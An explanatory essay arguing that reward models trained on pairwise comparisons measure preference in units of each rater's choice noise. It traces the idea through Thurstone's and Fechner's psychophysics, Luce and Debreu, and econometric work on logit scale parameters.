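# Choice noise as the unit of utility in reward models trained on comparisons

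## How comparisons become reward scores, and why the unit matters

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to train chatbots. To get them, developers usually have people pick the better of two answers, then use a statistical procedure to turn the picks into scores. When many people's picks go into one model, the size of a score difference depends on how consistently those people choose, and some people can be more consistent than others for reasons that have little to do with how much they care.

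Suppose two raters, Vera and Owen, each compare the same two responses ten times. Vera picks response A every time, while Owen picks response B six times and A four times. Suppose also that A is better than B for Vera by exactly as much as B is better than A for Owen. Since they care equally, their preferences ought to cancel. But if a single score for each response is fitted to all twenty picks, A gets the higher score, because fourteen picks favour A and six favour B. The result depends on the unit in which the score measures each person's preference. Nobody chose the unit used here, which comes from the inconsistency in people's choices.

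### Comparisons and what developers do with them

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and two responses to it, and marks the response that seems better. The chosen response may still be incorrect, because the rater only compares it with the other one. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognise good behaviour much more easily than they can specify it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory can contribute to AI alignment.

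Raters often report how strongly they prefer the response they choose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes early work at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep some of this information by requiring a larger score difference where raters had reported a clearer preference, but it dropped the idea for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale. In the usual pipeline, the scores can therefore reflect strength of preference only through how often one kind of response beats another.

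The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The developers first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 questions paired with good answers. They then split raters' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts into pairs and trained a reward model on those pairs. Finally, the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimiser adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limited how far the language model drifted from its starting version.

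Because of that penalty, the size of the reward gap (the difference between the scores a reward model gives two responses) matters as well as its sign. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues set out, each extra point of reward gap multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving the higher-scoring response rather than the other by the same factor. Two reward models could therefore rank every response the same way and still produce quite different chatbots.

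### How much of this survives in 2026

RLHF dominated discussion of chatbot training in early 2023, but it is now one of several components of that training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers reward the model for passing the check, without using raters. For other tasks, they increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model uses to grade each response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the published training recipes of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. Language models also make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine comparison less than a cent, though he adds that the leading laboratories still guard their human data as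 a competitive advantage.

Reward models are still commonly trained on comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reports that the pairwise formula described below "dominates current practice". The main alternative is the generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before judging the responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on one of Nvidia's models, cites work in which generative reward models generalise better, while Lambert finds that they tend to score lower on tests designed for reward models. Size may explain part of the disagreement. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a score did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models gained much more from an increase to 32 billion.

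Many generative reward models learn from comparisons too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains its generative reward model on preference pairs, using much the same loss as a model that outputs only a score, and converts the output into a predicted win rate, which serves as the reward. As recently as October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described a model trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, so that its conversational skill could be passed on to the final product. The question about units matters most where a pairwise loss fits the score directly. It is less clear how the question applies to a judge such as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reasons about two responses and then grades each for helpfulness, because the meaning of a one-point difference depends on how the judge learned to grade.

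### The Bradley–Terry formula

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The curve that turns a gap into a probability is called the link function, and here it is the logistic curve.

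Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimises the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, averaged over all comparisons.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 50 to every response's score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every gap, however, turns a predicted 73% into 88%, which won't fit the data if raters split 73 to 27. A gap of one point therefore has a definite meaning, which is that raters choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

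For a single rater, that describes only how reliably she chooses, which depends on two properties. The *utility gap*, written d, is how much better she finds one option than another, on a scale assumed common to everyone. Someone who cares more has a larger d. The *noise scale*, written s, is the spread of the random part of her choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions time pressure and ambiguity among the conditions under which raters work, and both could plausibly raise s without changing d. If the random part has the logistic form, she picks the option she prefers with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)). The ratio d/s is her *decisiveness*, and it is the only one of these quantities that we can infer from how often she chooses each option.

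In the opening example, Vera and Owen both have a utility gap of 1, in opposite directions. If Vera's noise scale is 0.2 and Owen's is 2.5, her decisiveness is 5 and his is 0.4, so she chooses A more than 99% of the time and he chooses B about 60% of the time. The choice probabilities would be the same if both had a noise scale of 1 but Vera's gap were 5 and Owen's 0.4. In that case, she would care more than twelve times as much as he does.

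(Asking the same person the same question ten times is a simplification. Real datasets are sparse, and a reward model has to work out how firmly people prefer one kind of response from many different pairs, which many different people have judged.)

Ordinary training has no separate s for Vera and for Owen. It fits one function to everybody's choices as though one person had made them all. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and that, when they disagree, each is giving a noisy reading of the same truth. That assumption is sensible if Vera and Owen are both trying to say which of two proofs contains an error, and if Vera is more accurate, her choices should count for more. But suppose they disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle with a grieving user because they want different things. Owen's wavering is then no evidence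 that Vera is right. Fitting one score settles a conflict between them, and the way it does so needs some other justification.

### What a sum of utilities requires

One could naturally defend a pooled score on utilitarian grounds, as a way to choose the response that does the most total good, counting everybody. Whether it does this depends on what kind of number a utility is.

An ordinal utility records only the order of a person's preferences. If A gets 3 and B gets 1, the person prefers A, and scores of 300 and 1 would mean the same thing. In a cardinal utility, the differences between scores are also meaningful, so one improvement can be twice as large as another. Temperature works this way. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

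Bradley–Terry scores are cardinal in the sense that stretching the gaps between them changes the predictions. Economists classically derive cardinal utility from choices among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices among lotteries satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a cardinal utility, and Lambert cites their theorem as the theoretical justification for building reward functions. A reward model uses a slightly odd source instead, inferring the differences in utility from how often people choose against the general trend. The two methods may not agree about the same person.

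Even if we had a good cardinal scale for Vera and another for Owen, we would not know how to compare them. Comparing *levels* means judging that one person is better off than another overall, while comparing *units* means judging that one person's gain is larger than another person's loss. We may be able to make either judgement without the other. For example, a patient in severe pain is plainly worse off than her doctor, but it may be unclear which of them would benefit more from an afternoon in the sun.

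A utilitarian adds up everyone's utility and prefers the option with the larger total. Write V for Vera's utility and O for Owen's. The total under A minus the total under B comes to

(V(A) + O(A)) − (V(B) + O(B)) = (V(A) − V(B)) − (O(B) − O(A))

The right-hand side contains Vera's gain from A and Owen's loss from A, and nothing else. Suppose Vera's life is going splendidly whatever the chatbot answers, and add 100 to both of her utilities to reflect it. The 100 cancels. Multiply her utilities by ten instead, and the verdict can flip. So a sum of utilities needs a common unit and can do without a common zero, at least as long as the same people exist under both options. (A rule that favours whoever is worst off needs levels, because it has to identify that person first.)

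Reward models discard levels, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A utilitarian can accept that, but she needs a common unit, and choice frequencies do not supply one. In the first story about Vera and Owen, the utility gaps are 1 and 1, and she is indifferent between the two responses. In the second, they are 5 and 0.4, and she should firmly prefer A. Anyone who measures each person's gap in units of that person's own noise gets 5 and 0.4 in both stories, and so prefers A in both. Pooled training does not add up those two figures, because the link function flattens at large gaps and so limits how much a very decisive rater can count, but in this example it also favors A.

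Lambert mentions that some theorists assume interpersonal comparison of utility to get around the impossibility theorems of voting theory. A developer who pools raters' choices and then treats the reward gap as the amount of good at stake has made a comparison of that kind, usually without arguing for it. One tradition in economics, which goes back to Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century, does argue for something close to it. This tradition counts utility in just-noticeable differences, the smallest gaps that a person can reliably detect.

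## Measuring by confusion: Fechner's and Thurstone's scales

The just-noticeable difference (jnd) comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Early psychophysicists could weigh an object but had no instrument to measure how heavy it felt, so they counted how often people made mistakes when comparing weights. If a person often confuses two weights, they presumably feel nearly the same to her. Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation on this idea in 1860. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone extended it to things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of a crime. His model is closely related to the Bradley–Terry formula, and it shows what one has to assume to get a single unit from people's inconsistency.

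### From Weber's law to Fechner's scale

Ernst Weber, a German physiologist, found that the smallest difference people can detect grows in proportion to what they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 will need about 1,050 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. "Just tell" is vague, because the same person gets the same pair right on some trials and wrong on others. Thurstone gives a precise version in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927). For any chosen success rate between 0 and 100%, usually 75%, the ratio between two stimuli that a person distinguishes at that rate is constant, however large the stimuli are.

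Weber's law relates grams to error rates and does not mention sensations. Fechner added the assumption that every jnd is an equal step in sensation, which lets us measure a sensation by counting steps. Starting at 100 grams, with each step 5% heavier than the last, the weight after n steps is 100 × 1.05ⁿ. The number of steps up to a weight R is therefore

n = log(R/100) / log(1.05)

It takes about 14 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 14 to get from 200 to 400. Each doubling of the weight adds the same amount of sensation. The general form is Fechner's law, S = K log R, where S is the sensation and K is a constant.

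The obvious objection is that two differences can be equally easy to notice without feeling equally large. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, whom Thurstone quotes, complained that the usual experiments determine people's errors of observation and seem "not to measure at all the quantity of sensation". Thurstone agreed that the two laws are separate. An experimenter could test Fechner's law with weights that nobody ever confuses, by asking people to pick out a series that feels evenly spaced. Someone with perfect discrimination might still have logarithmic sensations, but she would have no error rates for Weber's law to describe. Thurstone showed that the same data will support both laws if people's perception of every stimulus is equally unsteady. If it isn't, one law can hold while the other fails. (Edgeworth's ethical use of the jnd needs an assumption like Fechner's, extended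 to steps in different people's minds.)

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone treats the unsteadiness as a quantity in its own right. He supposes that a person who looks at a specimen of handwriting has some reaction to it, which he calls the *discriminal process*, and he leaves open whether it is psychical, neural or chemical. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Its most common value is the specimen's scale value, S, and its standard deviation is the *discriminal dispersion*, σ. For example, a specimen that seems excellent one day and mediocre the next has a large dispersion.

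When the person compares two specimens, she has a reaction to each and picks whichever is higher at that moment. The difference between the reactions also varies. On average it equals S₁ − S₂, and its standard deviation depends on both dispersions and on how the two reactions move together. This gives the full law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the proportion of choices for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations with the normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 69% gives 0.5, 84% gives 1 and 93% gives 1.5. The correlation r is positive if, say, a generous mood raises her opinion of both specimens, and negative if seeing a fine specimen makes the other look worse. If S measures how good the options are for her, the left-hand side is the utility gap d, the square root is the noise scale s, and x₁₂ is her decisiveness, d/s.

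The law also shows where Fechner's assumption can fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagines three specimens, A, B and C, each one and a half times as ambiguous as the one before. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, yet the gap between B and C on the scale is one and a half times the gap between A and B.

Thurstone did not claim to know that a single judge's reactions follow a normal curve. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as whatever spacing of the stimuli makes the reactions normal. This definition can still fail, because the same spacing must make the reactions to every specimen normal. If no spacing does, the predicted proportions will not match the observed ones.

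The full law has too many unknowns to use, since every new pair brings its own correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases. Case I keeps a separate dispersion for each specimen but assumes a single correlation throughout. With five specimens there are then nine unknowns and ten observed proportions, so a solution is just possible. Case II applies the same equation to a group of people who each judge every pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV adds that the dispersions differ only modestly, which makes the equation linear. Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal. The square root is then the same number for every pair, and

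S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 · σ · x₁₂

Every gap is now a multiple of one σ, which serves as the unit. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, later showed that Case V requires only equal correlations, not zero ones. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be more useful. But Case V is the closest to a standard reward model, which also has the same amount of noise for all comparisons.

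In Case II, which covers a group of judges, the normal curve is a factual assumption about how opinions are distributed. For a single judge, it is part of the definition of the scale. Thurstone considered the assumption safe for handwriting "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Raters who disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle with a grieving user may be split in this way.

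### From a table of choices to a scale

Suppose one judge compares four specimens, A to D, many times. The left half of the table below shows the results when all four dispersions are equal. The right half shows the results when the quality of each specimen is unchanged but D's dispersion is doubled, perhaps because D is beautifully written in an odd style.

| Comparison | Choices, equal dispersions | x | Choices, D's dispersion doubled | x |
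|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 69.1% | 0.50 | 69.1% | 0.50 |
| C over B | 69.1% | 0.50 | 69.1% | 0.50 |
| C over A | 84.1% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| D over C | 69.1% | 0.50 | 62.4% | 0.32 |
| D over B | 84.1% | 1.00 | 73.6% | 0.63 |
| D over A | 93.3% | 1.50 | 82.9% | 0.95 |

A specimen's Case V scale value is the average of its x against all four specimens, with 0 for the comparison with itself and a minus sign where it usually loses. In the left half, A's average is (0 − 0.50 − 1.00 − 1.50)/4 = −0.75, and the averages for B, C and D are −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Since the zero point is arbitrary, we can add 0.75 to each value to get 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two reactions, 1.414σ. A jnd at the usual 75% is about 0.67 of this unit.

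The same procedure applied to the right half gives 0, 0.45, 0.91 and 1.09. The gap between C and D has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.18, although the judge's typical opinion of D hasn't changed. Case V assumes that all items are equally ambiguous, so the extra wavering over D makes its estimated quality closer to that of the others. A, B and C are still evenly spaced, though their gaps are 9% smaller. Mosteller proved in a companion paper that if one item's dispersion differs from the rest, Case V spaces the others properly and misplaces only that one.

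An analyst who knew the dispersions could correct the error by using the full law. The standard deviation of a difference involving D is now 1.58 units instead of 1, and 0.32 × 1.58 is about 0.50 again. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a way to estimate each item's dispersion and a test of whether Case V is adequate. The method works because it measures the dispersions relative to one another on one judge's scale. It does not give that judge's overall noise in any outside unit, and the next section proves that her choices cannot give it.

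### Crimes, nationalities and other things without a weight

Thurstone's equation has no term for a physical quantity such as weight in grams, so he could apply it to opinions. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 pairs of 19 offences and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. About 75% thought forgery worse than bootlegging. He first computed scale values by assuming equal dispersions, then estimated a separate dispersion for each offence.

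An experimenter can check a judgement of weight against a balance, but there is no correct answer for the seriousness of a crime, and Thurstone said plainly that he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it. He tested his scale for internal consistency instead. Forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a dispersion of 0.613, while seduction, then a criminal offence, had 2.273 and 0.438. From these figures he predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Most predictions came about as close, though some missed by 6 to 9 percentage points. This is decent evidence that one set of numbers can summarise the 171 proportions, but it doesn't show that a gap of one unit is the same amount of moral seriousness everywhere on the scale. Cattell's complaint therefore applies here too, and with crimes nobody can check whether the units are equal.

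The unit's meaning had also changed. Each student judged each pair once, so the proportions reflected disagreement among students, but Thurstone had to treat them as if one observer had wavered. He called this a weak point in the argument. If every student had been certain about every pair but they had disagreed with each other, the method would still have produced a scale, with its unit set by the spread of opinion in the group rather than by anyone's hesitation. The training data for a reward model built from many raters' comparisons mixes disagreement and hesitation in the same way.

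Thurstone knew that his next application was far from laboratory conditions. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he called it a "rather severe test", since ideally one observer would judge each pair several hundred times. A few years later he used Case V to compare attitudes before and after a film. According to the note *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*, 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, judged pairs of 13 delinquencies, watched a film about a gambler and then judged the pairs again. The test as a whole, according to the note, functioned differently the second time. This is a problem when noise is the unit, because if the scores spread out after a film, the children may have come to see larger differences between the offences, or their answers may only have become more consistent or more alike.

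### When choice probabilities give a cardinal scale

Thurstone assumed a normal curve and checked whether it fitted. Two later theorists asked what conditions choice probabilities must meet for such a scale to exist.

The psychologist Duncan Luce started from a simple axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). The odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what else is on the menu. He proved that if this holds, and no option is ever hopeless, each option has a positive number v such that

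P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

and that the v's are unique except for multiplying them all by the same constant. Taking logarithms turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with r = log v. For pairs, it means that odds multiply. If someone chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, she must choose A over C six times as often, or 86% of the time. Case V predicts 87% from the same two figures, so it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart. They differ in the assumed shape of the noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) includes the standard derivation of Luce's probabilities, which adds independent noise from a skewed distribution, the Gumbel, to each option's utility. With normal noise of equal variance, the result is Thurstone's Case V.

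A year earlier, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu had derived a utility scale without assuming a particular curve relating utility gaps to choice probabilities. His main condition is that if a person chooses A over B at least as reliably as C over D, she must also choose A over C at least as reliably as B over D. This must hold if larger utility gaps go with more reliable choices, because u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) is the same inequality as u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). Debreu proved that if the condition holds and the options are varied enough for every intermediate probability to occur, there is a utility function whose larger gaps always go with more reliable choices. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, which makes it cardinal.

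Both theorems show that the probabilities can be represented by differences in utility, but ratios would work equally well, because v carries the same information as log v. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weights language models' errors by how bad their consequences are, uses ratios. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons of the consequences and then exponentiates them. If the fitted model predicts that judges will pick one error as the worse of two three times out of four, that error gets three times the weight of the other. More consistent judges would have produced larger ratios. According to the benchmark's documentation, comparisons determine only relative differences, and the absolute unit is a modelling choice. The benchmark sets the median weight at 2.

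Real choices may also violate Debreu's condition. If two chatbot responses are identical except for a typo, nearly every rater will pick the clean one, although it is hardly better. Two very different responses might split the same raters evenly, even if the typical gap in quality is larger. Thurstone's full law can account for this through r, the correlation between the reactions to the two responses. If both dispersions are 1, a gap of 0.2 produces 56% agreement when r is 0 and 92% when r is 0.99. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on tests of random choice in economics, describes a similar family of models that divide the utility gap by a term that depends on the pair. If that term varies much, the frequency of a choice is a poor guide to the size of the gap, even for one person.

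### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Thurstone's ideal observer judges each pair hundreds of times, which is hard for people because they get bored and remember their earlier answers. A language model can easily be asked the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked a model about each sampled pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, and fitted a mean and a variance to every outcome, as in Thurstone's Case III. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92% of its preferences on pairs left out of the fit, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random.

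Researchers fit these scales to each model separately, so each scale has its own unit. Multiplying all of a model's means and standard deviations by ten would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Researchers usually set the unit by convention, but giving two models the same numerical spread does not show that they care equally about anything. Mazeika and colleagues give another reason why utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to hearing that it has. They measure how similar two models' values are with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the numbers, so the choice of unit does not affect the result. It would affect a claim that one model values a given outcome *more* than another does.

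Part of a language model's choice noise comes from a setting, the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) left it at the default of 1.0 when fitting the same kind of utilities to 144 scenarios about schooling, asking about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. If a model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of its answer, and so doubles the utility gap in Bradley–Terry units. I doubt anyone would take this to mean that the model's preferences had become twice as strong.

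Changes in consistency are just as hard to interpret when they come from training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents and checked whether their unrelated preferences survived. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices and reported the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of items, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other, on a scale from 0 for random choices to 100 for complete consistency. For Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the average fell from 65.3 to 33.4. Nutter and colleagues interpret this as damage to the model's coherence, which is plausible because the documents had nothing to do with most of the items. But the average depends only on P, so it could have fallen just as far if the model's preferences had weakened while its noise stayed the same.

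A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the utilities affect a model's behavior outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted separate scales for seven models in four domains and predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were urged to try hard, their work won 77% of comparisons, so the judges could detect better work.

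Some researchers nevertheless want to use such scales to measure welfare. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence for feelings in language models, describes a study by Ren and colleagues that fitted Thurstonian utilities to models' preferences among conversations they had been through. Ren and colleagues also estimated a zero point to classify conversations as good or bad for the model. Thurstone's scales had no zero point, but adding one does not give different models a common unit. If one model scores a conversation at +2 and another scores it at −1, adding the two scores assumes that a standard deviation of noise represents the same amount of welfare in both models.

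## Why choices reveal only the ratio of preference to noise

A person's choices cannot show how large her utilities are, because multiplying her utilities and her noise by the same positive number leaves her choices unchanged. This can be proved for any noise distribution. Economists and sociologists encountered this problem long before reward models existed, when comparing groups of travellers, shoppers and scientists.

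### From utility plus noise to a choice rate

Suppose that a rater's opinion of a response at a given moment is its utility to her plus a random error:

U(A) = u(A) + e(A)

U(B) = u(B) + e(B)

She picks A if U(A) is larger than U(B), which happens when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than her utility gap, d = u(A) − u(B). So the probability that she picks A is the probability that this difference in errors is less than d. To get a formula, we only have to choose a distribution for the errors.

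If the errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ, their difference is normal with standard deviation s = 1.414σ. This gives the probit model, P(A over B) = Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It is Thurstone's Case V in different notation.

The logit model uses Gumbel errors instead. A Gumbel error can be written as −s · log(T), where T is the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Substituting this into the rule for picking A turns the choice into a race between two alarms. A's alarm goes off at an average rate of exp(u(A)/s) per minute and B's at a rate of exp(u(B)/s), and the rater picks whichever goes off first. The chance that A wins is its share of the total rate:

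P(A over B) = exp(u(A)/s) / (exp(u(A)/s) + exp(u(B)/s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

With s = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

If we multiply both utilities and both errors by the same positive number c, the rater's momentary opinions become c · U(A) and c · U(B), and the first is larger exactly when U(A) was larger than U(B). Every choice stays the same, so every choice probability does too. This holds for any noise distribution, and for a choice among ten options as well as between two. More data cannot distinguish the original rater from the rescaled one, because both would produce identical datasets of any size.

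For example, suppose Ines has a utility gap of 2 and a noise scale of 1, while Paul has a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 0.5. Both have a decisiveness (d/s) of 2, so in the logit model both pick A 88% of the time. Ines cares twice as much as Paul, but their choices can't reveal this, however many are observed. Their choice rates do reveal d/s, because the link function always rises and so gives each ratio a different rate. They also reveal which option each person prefers, because noise of this kind never makes someone pick the worse option more than half the time.

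Analysts deal with the spare parameter by fixing it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, include a noise scale in the choice probability, then set it to 1 "for simplicity". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a scale of 1 among the assumptions that reduce a more general reward model to Bradley–Terry. After this step, the fitted gaps are multiples of the chooser's noise, although the formula no longer contains a symbol for noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits a user's weights on several rewards, instead requires the weights to add up to 1 and leaves the noise free. If Ines and Paul put the same relative weights on those rewards, this method would give them the same weights and the same noise, although she has twice his utility gap and twice his noise.

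Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns students that a scale they cannot identify still exists, and to remember this when applying a model in a specific context. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, are less concerned about the scale. They derive the logit and probit models side by side and remark that the noise constants can be "absorbed in the utility values". In their view, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly so that a developer can pick the best one, and stretching the scores doesn't change a ranking. This is right for a single rater, but when Vera and Owen disagreed in the opening example, their noise determined which response ranked first, so the ranking depended on the absorbed constants.

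### Converting between units

A gap of 1 in the logit model is called one logit. Chess ratings and some chatbot leaderboards use Elo points, which follow the same logistic curve, scaled so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. One logit is therefore 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. The unit of a probit gap is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

| Choice rate | Logits | Standard deviations (probit) | Elo points |
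|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 70 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 174 |
| 75% (one jnd) | 1.10 | 0.674 | 191 |
| 88.1% | 2.00 | 1.18 | 347 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 382 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | 512 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 798 |

The logit figures are larger partly because the standard logit model sets the noise higher. According to SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the error on each option has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6. The difference between two such errors has twice that variance, 3.29, and a standard deviation of 1.81. The two curves also have different shapes, so no single number converts one column into the other. A logit figure is 1.63 times the probit figure at a choice rate of 75% and 1.98 times at 99%.

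In the logit model, the odds of picking A are exp(d/s), so doubling the noise s takes the square root of the odds. A 90% preference, which is odds of nine to one, becomes odds of three to one, or 75%. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use this example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* to explain temperature, their name for s. They point out that doubling the temperature is the same as halving every difference in quality. They used simulated raters to test a method for correcting faulty reward functions. In one simple simulated environment, raising the raters' temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 did not change the method's results, but doubling it made them worse.

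### How economists and sociologists met the problem

Economists use logit models to work out what people want from, say, a train service. Each attribute, such as minutes of travel or cost, has a coefficient that measures how much one more unit of it changes utility. Each fitted coefficient is an estimate of the true coefficient divided by the noise scale, so every attribute seems to matter less to people who answer carelessly.

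In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare two datasets despite this. Suppose one survey gives coefficients of −0.04 per minute and −0.10 per krone, and a second gives −0.08 and −0.20. Their method fits one model to both surveys, with the same coefficients for everyone and one extra parameter for the relative scale. If this model fits about as well as two separate models, the groups have the same tastes up to a multiple, and analysts then test whether that multiple differs from 1. Here the multiple is 2, which analysts usually take to mean that the first group is noisier, rather than that the second group minds delay and expense twice as much.

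The second group could equally well care twice as much about both time and money. Economists can usually ignore this possibility because they want to know about trade-offs. Both groups would pay 0.4 kroner to save a minute, and the noise scale cancels out of that ratio. But a utilitarian who wants to add one group's gains to the other's losses needs to know the noise scale.

Sociologists compare coefficients between groups directly, which is riskier. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, gives the example of 301 male and 177 female biochemists working as assistant professors. In separate logit models, each published article raised the odds of promotion in a given year by about 8% for men and 4% for women (coefficients of 0.0737 and 0.0340), and the difference was statistically significant. Allison pointed out that each coefficient is the true effect divided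 by the spread of everything the model leaves out. If women's careers varied more for unmeasured reasons, all of their coefficients would be smaller, even if universities gave men and women the same credit for each article. The software's output can't show such a difference in spread, because the logit model fixes the error variance at 3.29. Williams (2012), in *Comparing Logit & Probit Coefficients*, prints Allison's results with that same value for both men and women.

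A model in which both the true effects and the noise differ between groups has no unique solution. Allison therefore assumed that at least one true effect is the same for both groups. The ratio of the two fitted coefficients for that variable then gives the ratio of the noise scales, which one can use to rescale the other coefficients. When he assumed that *all* the effects were equal, he estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 26% lower for men, and the model did not fit significantly worse than one with separate coefficients (p = 0.13). When he also let the effect of articles differ, the estimates were 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, and the difference was no longer significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, since the estimate for women is still little more than half the estimate for men, and Allison told readers to draw no conclusions about biochemists from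 it. But the analysis shows that an ordinary significance test cannot distinguish a smaller effect from greater noise in a group.

Someone who only wants to predict promotions can ignore this problem, and Allison accepts that the raw coefficients may be fine for describing a population. Likewise, a developer who only wants to predict which response raters will choose doesn't need to separate d from s. She does need to separate them if she treats the predicted gap as an amount of benefit.

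Later researchers dropped Allison's assumption, let both noise and tastes vary from person to person, and relied on the pattern of choices to tell them apart. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this cannot work. If people differ only in noise, someone with a large coefficient for time should have a proportionally large one for cost. Differences in taste can break that proportion, but they can also preserve it if tastes are correlated, as when someone who hates delay also hates expense. The data contain only the product of scale and taste for each person, and many pairs of distributions give the same distribution of products.

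Hess and Rose's demonstration uses 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each choosing up to eight times between two routes that differed in time and cost. They first assumed that tastes were normally distributed. Letting the noise scale also vary from person to person added one parameter and raised the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 307 units. A gain of about 2 would have been statistically significant. The improvement might come entirely from a more flexible distribution, because the product of a random scale and a normal taste can take more shapes than a normal distribution can. It therefore doesn't prove that people's noise varies, as earlier researchers would have concluded.

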